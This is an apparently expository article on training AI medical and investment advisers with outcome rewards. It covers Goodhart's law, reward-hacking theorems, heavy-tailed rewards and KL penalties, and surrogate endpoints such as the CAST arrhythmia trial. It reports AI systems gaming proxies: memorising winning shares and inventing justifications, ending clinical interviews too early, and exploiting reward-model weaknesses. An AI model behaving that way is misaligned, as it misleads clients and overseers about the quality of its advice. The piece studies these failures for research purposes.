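# Training AI advisers on patient and market outcomes: how proxy rewards fail

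## What outcome rewards are and why AI advisers are trained on them

An AI adviser is an AI system that recommends a diagnosis, a treatment, an investment or a trade, whether or not a human carries out the recommendation. Many advisers are now large language models, which learn to produce text from a vast body of writing. Developers increasingly train them further with reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. The score is called the reward. An outcome reward depends on what happened after the advice, such as whether the patient lived or the portfolio beat the market, or on whether the final answer matched a recorded result, such as the diagnosis on file.

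The true goal of the advice is what the client wants from it, such as a longer and healthier life or more wealth at a risk they accept. Nobody can give a training program that goal as a number, so developers choose a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the true goal, and reward that. Training can raise the proxy while the advice gets no better, or gets worse. When a system raises the proxy in ways that do not serve the true goal, researchers call it reward hacking.

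### Two advisers in training

Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, trained a small language model to diagnose disease from tissue samples. The model reads a patient's history and a description of the tissue under the microscope. It lists candidate diagnoses, likeliest first, and asks for further tests. A simulator supplies the results, and the model gives its answer. Then a larger language model acts as the verifier: it compares the list with the diagnosis in the original case report and issues the reward. If the right diagnosis stands at place $i$ in a list of $n$, the main part of the reward is

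$$R = \frac{e^{-i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-j/\tau}}$$

and if the right diagnosis is missing, it is zero. The constant $\tau$ sets how steeply the reward falls with rank; for cases with test results the team used 1.5. At that setting a list with only the right diagnosis on it earns 1. The same diagnosis at the top of a list of three earns about 0.56, and at the bottom about 0.15.

The model attempts the same case several times, and the training program compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Suppose three attempts earn 0.56, 0.15 and 0. The average is 0.24, so the program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the first attempt more probable and the other two less. Over 959 published cases and about 40 hours of computing, these small adjustments add up to a new policy, the rule the model uses to choose what to do in each situation. The new policy favours naming the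 recorded disease early and listing little else. The training worked by its own measure, since the model overtook much larger ones at including the right disease in its list of candidates. But the reward does not measure any patient's health, and doctors had finished with these cases before the model saw them.

*Trade-R1* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains an investment adviser through the same loop with a different score. Each prompt contains one day's Chinese financial news, trading data and market commentary, plus an instruction to adopt one of 15 investing styles, such as "dividend detective". The model answers each prompt eight times, each time writing out its reasoning and picking a portfolio of shares. In the simplest version, the reward is the portfolio's excess return, which is its return over the next ten days minus that of the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies. If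 the eight portfolios beat the index by 1% on average and one of them beats it by 4%, training makes that one more probable, along with the reasoning written with it.

When a model is rewarded for a gain, the reasoning it gave also gets credit, whether or not that reasoning contributed to the gain. Sun and colleagues found that a model rewarded only on returns tends to memorise the shares that did well during the training period and to invent justifications for them. Medical advisers have the same problem. Murphy and Saenz (2026) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* that when a model asks a patient several questions before deciding, a single final score cannot show which question mattered. Training therefore makes the useful and useless questions more or less likely together.

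### Why designers reach for outcomes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots, is an alternative to outcome rewards. It rewards the answers that human raters prefer, which works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. But patients usually cannot tell whether a drug recommendation is right, and most savers are no better at judging a portfolio. If the reward is the client's approval, training favours advice that sounds good because it is fluent, confident or in line with what the client already believed.

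Expert raters would do better, but they are expensive and they disagree. Silver and Sutton (2025), two leading reinforcement learning researchers, raise a different objection in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that if experts rate advice before anyone acts on it, a system trained on those ratings cannot discover strategies that the experts underrate. They propose using "grounded rewards", which are signals that come from the world after the action. A hypothetical health assistant, for example, might learn from its user's resting heart rate, hours of sleep and activity. They also list profit and stock prices as usable signals. People's own reports count if they describe a consequence, so a patient's report of how bad the headache was after the tablet is grounded, but a doctor's opinion of the prescription is not. They suggest combining several signals into a reward that suits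 the user's goal and correcting it over time using the user's satisfaction, rather than maximising one fixed number.

Developers also train on outcomes because the data is easy to get. Hospitals and exchanges already keep records. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey of medical AI agents, recommends automatically checkable rewards because they scale without human labelling. Such rewards had already worked in mathematics, where a program can compare an answer with the known solution, and in coding, where it can run the code against tests. Medicine and finance looked like the next fields to try them in.

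### Between Go and health advice

How far that success carries over depends on the task. Go is at one extreme, because a computer can work out from the rules who won, and winning is all anyone wants from a Go program. AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go program, learned from this win-or-loss signal. Better play always means more wins, however strong the program gets. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people want, contrast Go with "fuzzy" tasks, for which no simple calculation gives an adequate training signal. Their usual example is health advice.

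Patient and market outcomes look like Go at first sight. A program can compute them, and nobody's taste comes into it. The comparison holds up less well on inspection:

| Signal | When it arrives | How much is luck | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Win at Go | End of the game | Almost none | Nothing |
| Match with a recorded diagnosis | At once | Little | Whether the record was right, and whether the patient got better |
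| Biomarker, such as blood pressure | Days to months | Some | Whether moving the number lengthens life |
| Survival to a set date | Weeks to years | A good deal | Quality of life, and what another treatment would have done |
| Ten-day excess return | Ten days | Most of it | The risk the portfolio took, and everything after day ten |

These outcomes have the same form as the reward signal in Go, but they also have most of the problems of a fuzzy task. In medicine, the recorded diagnosis is the closest thing to a win at Go because it is instant and nearly free of chance, but it is also the furthest from what the patient came for. Survival is much closer to the true goal, but it arrives late and depends on a great deal besides the advice. Sun and colleagues fairly describe market returns as verifiable but noisy. Noise is not the only problem, because even an adviser with a perfectly reliable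 record of high ten-day returns might be taking risks its client would refuse.

### From outcomes to process

Designers can rely on outcomes to different degrees when they train an adviser. In 2022 Ought, a research organisation that builds AI tools for reasoning, described a range of options, using a business decision adviser as one example. At one end, developers train a neural network to make trades, launch products and hire people, and reward it according to the business returns that follow. This approach is modelled on MuZero, a program that mastered Go, chess and shogi without human examples. The adviser learns to do whatever looks good in hindsight. At the other end is process supervision, in which a judge rewards the quality of the reasoning or the steps without waiting for the result. The adviser learns to imitate decisions that look good in foresight to a human supervisor, who uses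 AI tools to help evaluate them thoroughly. In between, the adviser imitates decisions that humans chose in advance, and an opaque predictor of long-term results breaks the tie when several look equally good.

Ought prefers the process end of the spectrum, partly because it expects capable systems to game outcome measures. This conflicts directly with the position of Silver and Sutton, who want to escape reliance on a supervisor's prejudgement because they think it limits performance. Ought relies on that same foresight, which it sees as a way to know why the adviser recommends what it does. Ought also concedes that training the whole system directly on any single metric will almost always produce better results on that metric.

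Most of the new advisers are trained on a mix of outcome rewards and credit for the steps along the way. Hua and colleagues add a small bonus of 0.1 when the tests the model requests could distinguish between its candidate diagnoses. The fuller versions of Sun and colleagues' adviser combine the market return with a score for whether the reasoning fits the evidence. *MedAction* (2026) trains a 27-billion-parameter model with an all-or-nothing reward for the correct diagnosis, plus credit for a test if the model's leading guess is no further from the truth afterwards.

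### Who trains on real outcomes

Medical AI advisers described in published research learn mostly from simulated patients and old records. In *ResidencyRL*, a Google project, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini on a pool of 57,000 generated cases in which another language model plays the patient, sometimes an evasive or hostile one. An automated rater scores the whole encounter on six qualities, including diagnostic accuracy, and deducts points for safety failures. In blinded comparisons on 97 cases, clinicians preferred the trained version 87.6% of the time, but the team says the system still needs testing in real clinical work.

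Their paper also compares 14 medical systems by how developers built them, and it lists none as having learned from the later health of live patients. The closest is the AI Clinician of 2018, which learned to dose fluids and blood-pressure drugs from intensive-care records, with survival as the reward. Other people had chosen those patients' treatments years earlier. SymptomAI talked to 13,917 people through a Fitbit app, but its developers steered it with written instructions and did not train it on those people's later health. A company could still be training on live outcomes without publishing a paper about it, for example by connecting its assistant to users' health data.

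Silver and Sutton give biomarkers a leading role, but the conversational systems on that list are rewarded for diagnoses, useful tests and rubric scores. The survey also covers systems that write radiology reports, where the reward depends on whether the structures, abnormalities and measurements in the report match the evidence.

In finance, published work uses historical prices. Sun and colleagues trained on prices from July 2024 to June 2025 and tested on the following four months. *AlphaPilot* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to write formulas that rank shares by expected return, with feedback from an evaluator that runs each formula on real market data. In backtests (trials on past prices), the agents returned an average of 42.93% on one group of Chinese shares and 54.19% on another. Neither project used clients' money. Trading firms have strong reasons not to disclose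 systems that handle clients' money, so the public record probably understates how much live training happens.

The gap between historical and live data is narrower in finance than in medicine, at least for small investors, because past prices show what any modest portfolio would have earned, even if nobody held it. A medical record shows only what happened under the treatment the patient received.

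### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, which comes from monetary policy, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once someone makes it a target. In the early 1970s central banks began setting money supply targets to fight inflation, and each country tended to pick the measure of money that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, often worst for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. A first-person account of the episode, *Goodhart’s law* (2018), calls this a throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Later versions dropped the qualification "tend to". In a 1984 wording quoted in *Changing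 Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018), the regularity "will collapse", and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote in 1997 that "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Researchers have since distinguished four forms of the law, each with its own mechanism.

A doctor who reaches the right decision has usually taken the history and ordered the tests, but training a medical adviser on outcomes may weaken this link between correct decisions and careful work. To test this, Murphy and Saenz built three simulated clinical tasks simple enough for a computer to work out the best possible sequence of questions. They rewarded a language model for its final action, minus a small penalty per question. Average reward often rose, but the model began deciding too early, sometimes after a single question. In one simulated case of high-risk abdominal pain, the best sequence gathers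 four findings before emergency treatment, while the trained model made its final decision after one. The researchers chose that case as an illustration, and their held-out diagnostic set contained only two high-risk patients, so how often such a model would miss an emergency remains unknown. The penalty was bound to shorten the interviews somewhat, but the best sequence still gathered all four findings under the same penalty.

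## The mathematics of maximising an imperfect measure

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant set out the four forms of Goodhart's law in 2018. A cure for one may do nothing for another.

In the regressional form, the proxy is the goal plus something else, such as luck, so selecting for high scores also selects for that other part. A saver who buys last year's best fund is choosing it for a return that came partly from skill but mostly from luck that year.

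In the extremal form, the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not outside it. Among patients with high blood pressure, a lower reading usually means a lower risk of stroke, but an adviser that keeps lowering the reading will eventually cause patients to faint.

In the causal form, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but the proxy does not cause the goal. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) explains that intervening on one may therefore leave the other unchanged. For example, fit people tend to have slow resting heart rates, but taking a drug that slows the heart does not make a person fit.

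In the adversarial form, someone games the proxy on purpose. A trader whose bonus depends on closing prices can buy heavily in the last minute of the day to raise them. The system being trained can also game the proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of chatbot training, says its results probably don't capture this form because its models were too weak to carry it out, and warns that those results might not hold for stronger models.

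### Choosing by a noisy score

The regressional form has a simple formula. Suppose a measured result $P$ is the sum of what the client cares about, $V$, and noise $\varepsilon$. Suppose also that $V$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent and follow normal distributions with mean zero. Under these assumptions the best guess of $V$ from $P$ is a straight line through zero, $bP$. The right slope $b$ leaves no pattern in the errors, which means that $V-bP$ has no correlation with $P$:

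$$\operatorname{cov}(V-bP,\;P)=0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad b=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(V,P)}{\operatorname{var}(P)}$$

Because the noise is independent of $V$, the covariance of $V$ and $P$ is just $\operatorname{var}(V)$, and the variance of $P$ is $\operatorname{var}(V)+\operatorname{var}(\varepsilon)$. So

$$E[V\mid P]=P\times\frac{\operatorname{var}(V)}{\operatorname{var}(V)+\operatorname{var}(\varepsilon)}$$

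If investment advisers' skill varies with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points of return a year, and their luck with a standard deviation of 15, the expected fraction of an adviser's lead over the average that comes from skill is 4/(4 + 225), or about 0.017. An adviser who finishes a year 30 points above average, a result that roughly one in forty will match or beat, has an expected skill about 0.5 points above average. There is a 40% chance that this adviser is less skilled than average. A longer record would give a better estimate, because luck averages out over the years while skill persists.

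In this example, stricter selection always raises expected skill, but only slightly. The best of 1,000 such advisers would typically finish about 49 points above average and have an expected skill of about 0.9 points.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), which Garrabrant co-wrote, suggests that this is the easiest form to overcome, since Bayes' rule gives the correction, which is to multiply each score by its own fraction. The correction changes the choice only when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose one adviser runs a volatile portfolio, with luck of 30 points, and beats the average by 40. Another runs a steady one, with luck of 5 points, and beats it by 10. The volatile portfolio has the higher raw return, but after the correction its adviser has an expected skill of 0.2 points, compared with 1.4 for the steady adviser.

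All this depends on the noise having nothing to do with the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped that assumption. If the goal and the noise have covariance $c$, the fraction becomes

$$\frac{\operatorname{var}(V)+c}{\operatorname{var}(V)+\operatorname{var}(\varepsilon)+2c}$$

They proved that if the goal varies more than the noise, a case they call benign, selecting harder on the proxy still raises the goal without limit. Within the selected group, however, the proxy and the goal become almost uncorrelated, so the top scorers' ranking on the proxy is a poor guide to which of them best meet the goal.

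Market returns do not meet their condition, because luck varies far more than skill. The numerator can then turn negative. In the example above, this happens once the correlation between skill and luck falls below about −0.13, which is weak. Such a correlation could arise in a boom if the less skilled advisers had bought more of the fashionable shares that happened to rise. Anyone who hired that year's top performers would then get worse advisers than average.

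### No simplified proxy is safe everywhere

Training does more than choose from a fixed list of candidates. It adjusts a policy step by step, and the designer would like to know that no step can raise the proxy and lower the goal. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this wish into a definition. Let $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{goal}}(\pi)$ be the total proxy reward and true reward to expect from policy $\pi$. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

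$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')>J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{goal}}(\pi')<J_{\text{goal}}(\pi)$$

If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot earns a reward only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, since cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth more to the owner. If it earns a reward for the attic and the bedroom, and can only clean a room fully or not at all, the proxy is unhackable because no set of rooms that scores higher is worth less to the owner.

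A proxy that was safe for all-or-nothing policies becomes hackable once the robot can do things with some probability. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic, nine days in ten, and another always cleans only the kitchen. The first scores 0.9 on the proxy and the second scores zero, but their value to the owner is 0.9 and 1.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this holds generally. Their theorem covers any set of policies that includes some policy together with every slight change to the probabilities of its actions. On such a set, an unhackable proxy either gives every policy the same score or ranks all of them exactly as the goal does, unless the goal itself ranks all policies equally. Language models choose each word by probability, and training changes those probabilities slightly at each step, so the theorem's description of policies fits them.

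The proof uses the fact that a policy's expected reward is the sum of the rewards for each action in each situation, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. In the space of these frequencies, all policies with the same goal score lie on a flat surface, and so do all policies with the same proxy score. If the two sets of surfaces are not parallel, some small change in policy raises the proxy score and lowers the goal score. If they are parallel and both scores increase in the same direction, no such change exists, and the proxy and the goal rank every policy alike.

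The theorem therefore rules out a blanket guarantee for any simplified reward. A reward for survival to 90 days leaves out pain and disability, so some treatment policy will keep more patients alive to day 90 than another policy but serve patients worse. Considering only nearly deterministic policies does not solve the problem. Considering only policies that already score well on the proxy does not solve it either, because those policies can still vary enough for the proxy to rank a worse one higher.

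A non-trivial unhackable proxy can still be guaranteed to exist if the adviser has only a finite list of policies, such as 20 fixed treatment protocols. Skalse and colleagues gave a proof of this. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found a gap in the proof and closed it by adding a small condition that the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on a single line.

Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict. It counts a reversal of any size, including reversals between policies that training would never reach. They also write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking".

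Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a test closer to what a hospital would ask. They start from a base policy, for which the current practice of doctors would be a natural choice in medicine. A reasonable proxy is one that correlates with the goal in the situations the base policy meets. Reward hacking occurs if the policy $\pi^*$ that maximises the proxy serves the goal worse than the base policy did, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes as

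$$J_{\text{goal}}(\pi^*)<J_{\text{goal}}(\pi_{\text{base}})$$

Laidlaw and colleagues checked the definition in simulations that included blood-glucose control and a pandemic. In each, the proxy correlated with the goal under ordinary behaviour, but the correlation broke down under training, and the trained policy did worse than the base policy. So although a correlation in existing records is good evidence about existing practice, it is weak evidence about what a trained adviser will do.

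### Why the goal rises first and falls later

Skalse and colleagues showed that a harmful step exists. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains why training often takes helpful steps before harmful ones.

In an invented example, a clinic's adviser divides up to ten hours of staff time a week between tests, $x$, and follow-up calls, $y$. The proxy is $2x+y$, and the true benefit to patients is $x+2y$. Training starts from zero hours of each and raises the proxy as fast as possible, adding two hours of tests for each hour of calls. Patients benefit from both, so the true benefit rises too. The ten hours run out at 6.7 hours of tests and 3.3 of calls, where the proxy is 16.7 and the benefit is 13.3. After that, the adviser can raise the proxy only by replacing calls with tests. When all ten hours go to tests, the proxy has risen to 20 and the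 benefit has fallen to 10.

The proxy was just as good a measure after the turning point as before it. But at that point the adviser reached a limit, and from then on it could increase one thing only by reducing another.

Karwowski and colleagues give the general version. In the space of action frequencies, the possible policies form a solid with flat faces, whose corners are policies that never act at random. The proxy and the goal are each a direction in this space. If the angle between them is less than 90 degrees (in the clinic it is 37), a training path that starts inside the solid and follows the proxy direction also raises the goal score. When the path reaches a face, it must turn to follow that face, and the new direction may lower the goal score. The path may turn many times before it reaches the highest proxy score, and the goal score may start to fall at any turn. The proxy score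 also rises less steeply after each turn, which makes a fall in the goal score more likely late in training. A smaller angle between proxy and goal makes a fall less likely throughout.

To see how often this happens, they built small artificial worlds, such as grids to cross, cliffs to avoid and random networks of up to 512 states. In each world they chose a goal at random and made a series of proxies that ranged from close to the goal to far from it. They trained on each proxy at increasing strength and measured performance on the goal. Performance rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases, so the effect is neither inevitable nor limited to contrived examples. That figure depends on how they chose the proxies, so it does not estimate the risk in a hospital. Giving distant rewards less weight in training made the falls less severe.

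The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop. Let $\theta$ be the largest angle that the designer thinks possible between the proxy and the goal. Let $\eta_i$ be the list of action frequencies after training step $i$, and $R$ the proxy's list of rewards, keeping only the part that can make a difference between policies. Training should stop at the first step where

$$\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_{i+1})-J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_i)}{\lVert\eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\rVert}<\sin\theta\;\lVert R\rVert$$

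The left side is the proxy's gain per unit of change in behaviour. Once this gain drops to the threshold on the right side, at least one goal within the angle $\theta$ would fall if training continued. In the clinic, with $\theta$ at 37 degrees, the threshold is 1.34. The proxy gains 2.24 per unit before the hours run out and 0.71 per unit afterwards, so the rule stops training at that point, which is where the benefit peaks.

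The rule is pessimistic, though. If the patients' benefit had been $2x+y$, the same as the proxy, the rule would still have stopped training there, and the benefit would have stayed at 16.7 instead of rising to 20. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in the goal but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world.

The stopping rule also needs a reliable estimate of $\theta$, because it may give no protection if the true angle is larger than the designer believed. The designer must know the action frequencies too, which are easy to compute in a small grid but hard to estimate for a language model. The training path does not have to be ideal. An irregular path can make the rule stop at a poor point, but it cannot bring back the fall in true reward that the rule prevents.

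Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the turning point in advance for general-purpose AI, and they call for a limit on optimisation for that reason. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) does give an equation for it in a simpler setting, where a system drafts $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If $r(u)$ is the average true reward of answers at percentile $u$ of the proxy, the best $n$ satisfies

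$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1+n\log u)\,u^{\,n-1}\,du=0$$

The two results are consistent, because nobody can solve the equation without knowing $r(u)$. A designer who can measure the true goal on a sample of answers can estimate where to stop, but an investment firm that must wait years to learn whether advice was good would get those measurements too late.

### When errors have heavy tails

In the skill example, luck followed a normal distribution, under which extreme values are extremely rare. Market returns have heavy tails, which means the probability of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential decay as the value grows.

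The next table repeats the skill example with two kinds of luck, each with a standard deviation of 15 points. The heavy-tailed kind follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is often used to model market returns.

| Lead over the average | Expected skill, normal luck | Expected skill, heavy-tailed luck |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 points | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| 30 points | 0.52 | 0.43 |
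| 60 points | 1.05 | 0.25 |
| 90 points | 1.57 | 0.17 |

If luck is normally distributed, doubling an adviser's lead doubles its expected skill, but if luck is heavy-tailed, expected skill peaks at a lead of about 15 points and then falls back towards the average. A modest lead is better evidence of skill under heavy-tailed luck than under normal luck, because most heavy-tailed luck is small. A huge lead is almost certainly due to one freak event, so it provides almost no information about the adviser.

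Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, in general, if the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the selection cut-off eventually returns the expected goal to its average without selection. If the independent error has a light enough tail, the expected goal keeps rising with the cut-off, provided the goal has no upper limit.

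They also examined the standard safeguard in chatbot training, which subtracts a penalty from the reward when the new policy strays from the original model. The penalty is usually based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages, over the new policy's responses, the logarithm of how many times more likely each response is than under the original model. This safeguard can fail when scores have heavy tails. Suppose the original model has a chance of $1/t^3$ of scoring above $t$. If a new policy has a 1% chance of scoring above 1,000 and otherwise behaves as before, its average score rises by about 15 and its KL divergence is about 0.15. If it instead has a one in 10,000 chance of scoring above 100,000, the average rises by the same amount, but the divergence is only about 0.002. The policy can therefore get the same gain with a smaller penalty by aiming for rarer, higher scores.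 The client is no better off, because the policy almost always behaves as it did before.

Such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think other outcomes are more likely in ordinary chatbot training. They tested two reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers, and the scores looked light-tailed. Their example of a heavy-tailed reward is a stock-trading agent's profit.

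Capping the reward, an obvious fix, backfires in trading because the agent gets no extra reward or penalty for gains or losses beyond the cap. With a cap of 10% either way, consider a trade with a 98% chance of gaining 1% and a 2% chance of losing 90%. On average it loses 0.8%, but under the cap it appears to gain 0.8%, so training would favour it.

Maximising a measure can fail even when its error has light tails, if the error depends on the goal. In a counterexample adapted from Kwa and colleagues, the measure is exact for very good and very bad advisers and noisy only for those within one standard deviation of the average. The noise is normally distributed, averages zero for every adviser and has twice the spread of the goal. The highest scores then go almost entirely to middling advisers with lucky errors, so however high the cut-off, hardly anyone chosen is more than one standard deviation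 better than average.

The outcome is worse when heavy tails are combined with a harmful dependence. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, where pushing the measure too far is useless, from a strong form, where it does damage. Majka and El-Mhamdi built a case of the strong form in which the largest errors occur with the lowest values of the goal. As the cut-off rises, the expected goal falls to its minimum. Oddly, it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. Doubling the cut-off can divide the expected goal by four with one tail and by eight with a lighter one. An investment adviser would be in this position if the largest ten-day gains came from the most reckless portfolios.

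Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) partly address this problem in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which increases far more when a rare event becomes much more probable. In the jackpot example, the Rényi divergence of order 2 rises from about 11.5 to 16.1 as the jackpot moves further out, while the KL divergence falls.

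Zhang and colleagues proved that a fixed Rényi budget limits how far the average proxy score can inflate. The proof covers tails that shrink like $e^{-t^{k}}$ for some positive $k$, which includes many heavy tails but excludes power laws such as $1/t^3$, the usual description of large market moves. A budget of order 2 still limits inflation under a power law if the score has a finite variance. Limiting the proxy's inflation also doesn't guarantee that the goal improves. In their experiments, the new penalty kept the proxy closer to a stronger model's judgement than the KL penalty did. In some tests they created the heavy tails artificially by raising a chatbot's reward scores to powers as high as ten. In others, the extreme scores came from text that exploited weaknesses in the reward model.

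### Which assumptions fit medicine and markets

Most medical rewards are bounded. The diagnostic reward of Hua and colleagues runs from 0 to 1, and a patient either survives to a set date or does not. These limits prevent a single extreme score from dominating training. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) studies bounded scores, for which a heavy tail means instead that many answers score near the maximum. Small errors in the proxy then determine which answer ranks first.

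The independence assumption fails in medicine. Recorded diagnoses are probably wrong more often for rare and confusing diseases than for common ones, and an early measurement such as blood pressure can mislead in the same direction for every patient on a given drug. Errors like these do not average out with more data. Medicine also has limits on staff time, beds and how much treatment a body can take. In the geometry of Karwowski and colleagues, these limits are the faces that turn a training path away from the goal. Their geometry therefore describes the medical danger better than the theory of tails does, although their exact results assume a finite list of situations and actions.

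Medical advisers often train on simulated patients, which adds an error that the theorems about rewards don't cover. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the argument of Skalse and colleagues to simulators. A simulator is exploitable if one policy beats another in simulation but loses to it in reality. On large sets of policies, this is essentially unavoidable unless the simulator ranks every policy in its real order. For simulators, even a short, finite list of policies gives no general guarantee against exploitability. So even a perfect reward can favour the worse policy if the simulated patients are slightly wrong. The errors stay within a chosen tolerance if the adviser plans only a short way ahead, which suits a single prescription better than the care of a chronic disease.

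Markets violate nearly all the assumptions that make the regressional formula reassuring. Returns have heavy tails, luck varies much more than skill, and advisers who hold similar shares have the same good and bad years, so comparing more advisers does not average out the luck they share. The simulator problem does not arise for small investors, because past prices can be used to calculate what any portfolio would have returned.

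Even careful statistics can mislead when a model has to estimate what would have happened under a different decision. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities to improve their chances of work. They built the data so that no assignment could beat a random one. The standard method learns a model of outcomes from past assignments, picks the policy that looks best, and estimates its benefit with a model. In the simulation, this method estimated gains of around 60%. Published studies of real refugee programmes report gains of 22% to 75%.

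The usual defence is to choose the policy with one half of the data and evaluate it with the other, so that luck in the first half cannot inflate the result. This removes random noise, as in the regressional form, but models fitted to either half share the same systematic errors where data is thin, and the chosen policy steers towards those situations. Bastani and colleagues found the same reliance on models in 53 of 55 papers on data-driven decisions in the journal *Management Science*. After they shared their critique with the team behind one of the refugee studies, the team produced new estimates without a model of outcomes, and these did establish real gains.

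## Measures that stand in for a patient's health

Survival is close to what patients want, but it usually comes too late for training, and after so many decisions that it is hard to tell which ones mattered. So developers of medical advisers often reward something that arrives sooner or costs less to collect. This may be a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement such as blood pressure that stands in for a later result such as death. It may also be an entry in the health system's records, such as a bill.

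Drug researchers have used surrogate endpoints for decades, for much the same reasons. In a few large trials they also counted deaths, so there is good evidence of what can happen when doctors treat a surrogate marker.

### What a marker must do to replace survival

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a definition. A marker is a valid surrogate if testing whether a treatment affects the marker is also a valid way to test whether it affects the true outcome. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of statistical methods for surrogates, sets out the conditions he derived from this. The marker must predict the outcome, and the treatment's effect on the marker must change the average risk. The hardest condition to meet is

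$$\lambda_T(t\mid S,Z)=\lambda_T(t\mid S)$$

Here $\lambda_T$ is the death rate at time $t$ among patients still alive, $S$ is the patient's marker readings up to time $t$, and $Z$ is the treatment the patient received. The equation holds if knowing the treatment doesn't improve a forecast of the death rate that already uses the readings. The marker must therefore capture the treatment's whole effect on survival.

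An invented drug shows what can happen when it does not:

| | Without the drug | With the drug |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with a good reading | 50% | 90% |
| Deaths among patients with a good reading | 5% | 13% |
| Deaths among patients with a bad reading | 15% | 23% |
| Deaths among all patients | 10% | 14% |

In both groups, a patient with a good reading is 10 percentage points less likely to die, and the drug gives many more patients a good reading. If the drug acted only through the marker, deaths would fall from 10% to 6%. But it also damages the heart directly, which adds 8 points to everyone's risk, so deaths rise to 14%. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* defines it as a case where the treatment improves the marker and a better marker goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome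 worse. An adviser trained to produce good readings would learn to prescribe this drug to everyone.

Checking Prentice's condition would reveal the problem, because among patients with good readings, 5% die without the drug and 13% die with it. But the check requires counting deaths in both groups, which the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary.

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* covers two possible causes besides direct harm, both identified by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele. One is the causal form of Goodhart's law, as when scarring of the heart causes both the bad readings and the deaths. The other is that a treatment may improve the marker in the wrong people. A drug could improve the readings of 90 patients who were in no danger and worsen those of ten whose survival depended on them. The average reading would improve and more patients would die, even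 though the marker affects survival in some of them.

*Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that a marker can meet Prentice's conditions without any causal link between the treatment's effects on the marker and on the outcome, because the conditions do not account for shared causes. A 2024 checklist for trial designers, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, calls the conditions conceptually important but of limited practical use. A common alternative is to check across many trials whether the treatments that moved the marker most also saved the most lives.

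That check supports a marker only for treatments similar to those in the trials, but an adviser trained on the marker may choose a dose or combination that no trial has tested.

### Suppressing irregular heartbeats

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing them saved lives.

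The researchers recruited 2,309 patients with at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. They first tried the drugs on all of them and checked the effect with a portable heart monitor. A drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 patients, and only these patients entered the main trial. The researchers then randomly assigned them to receive either the drug or a placebo. The drug had therefore already succeeded, as measured by the marker, in every patient who received it in the main trial.

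The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) reported that 56 of the 730 patients who took encainide or flecainide died over an average of ten months, compared with 22 of the 725 on the matching placebo. The drugs had multiplied the death rate by about 2.5, and the researchers stopped that part of the trial. The final count in NEJM Journal Watch (1991) was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

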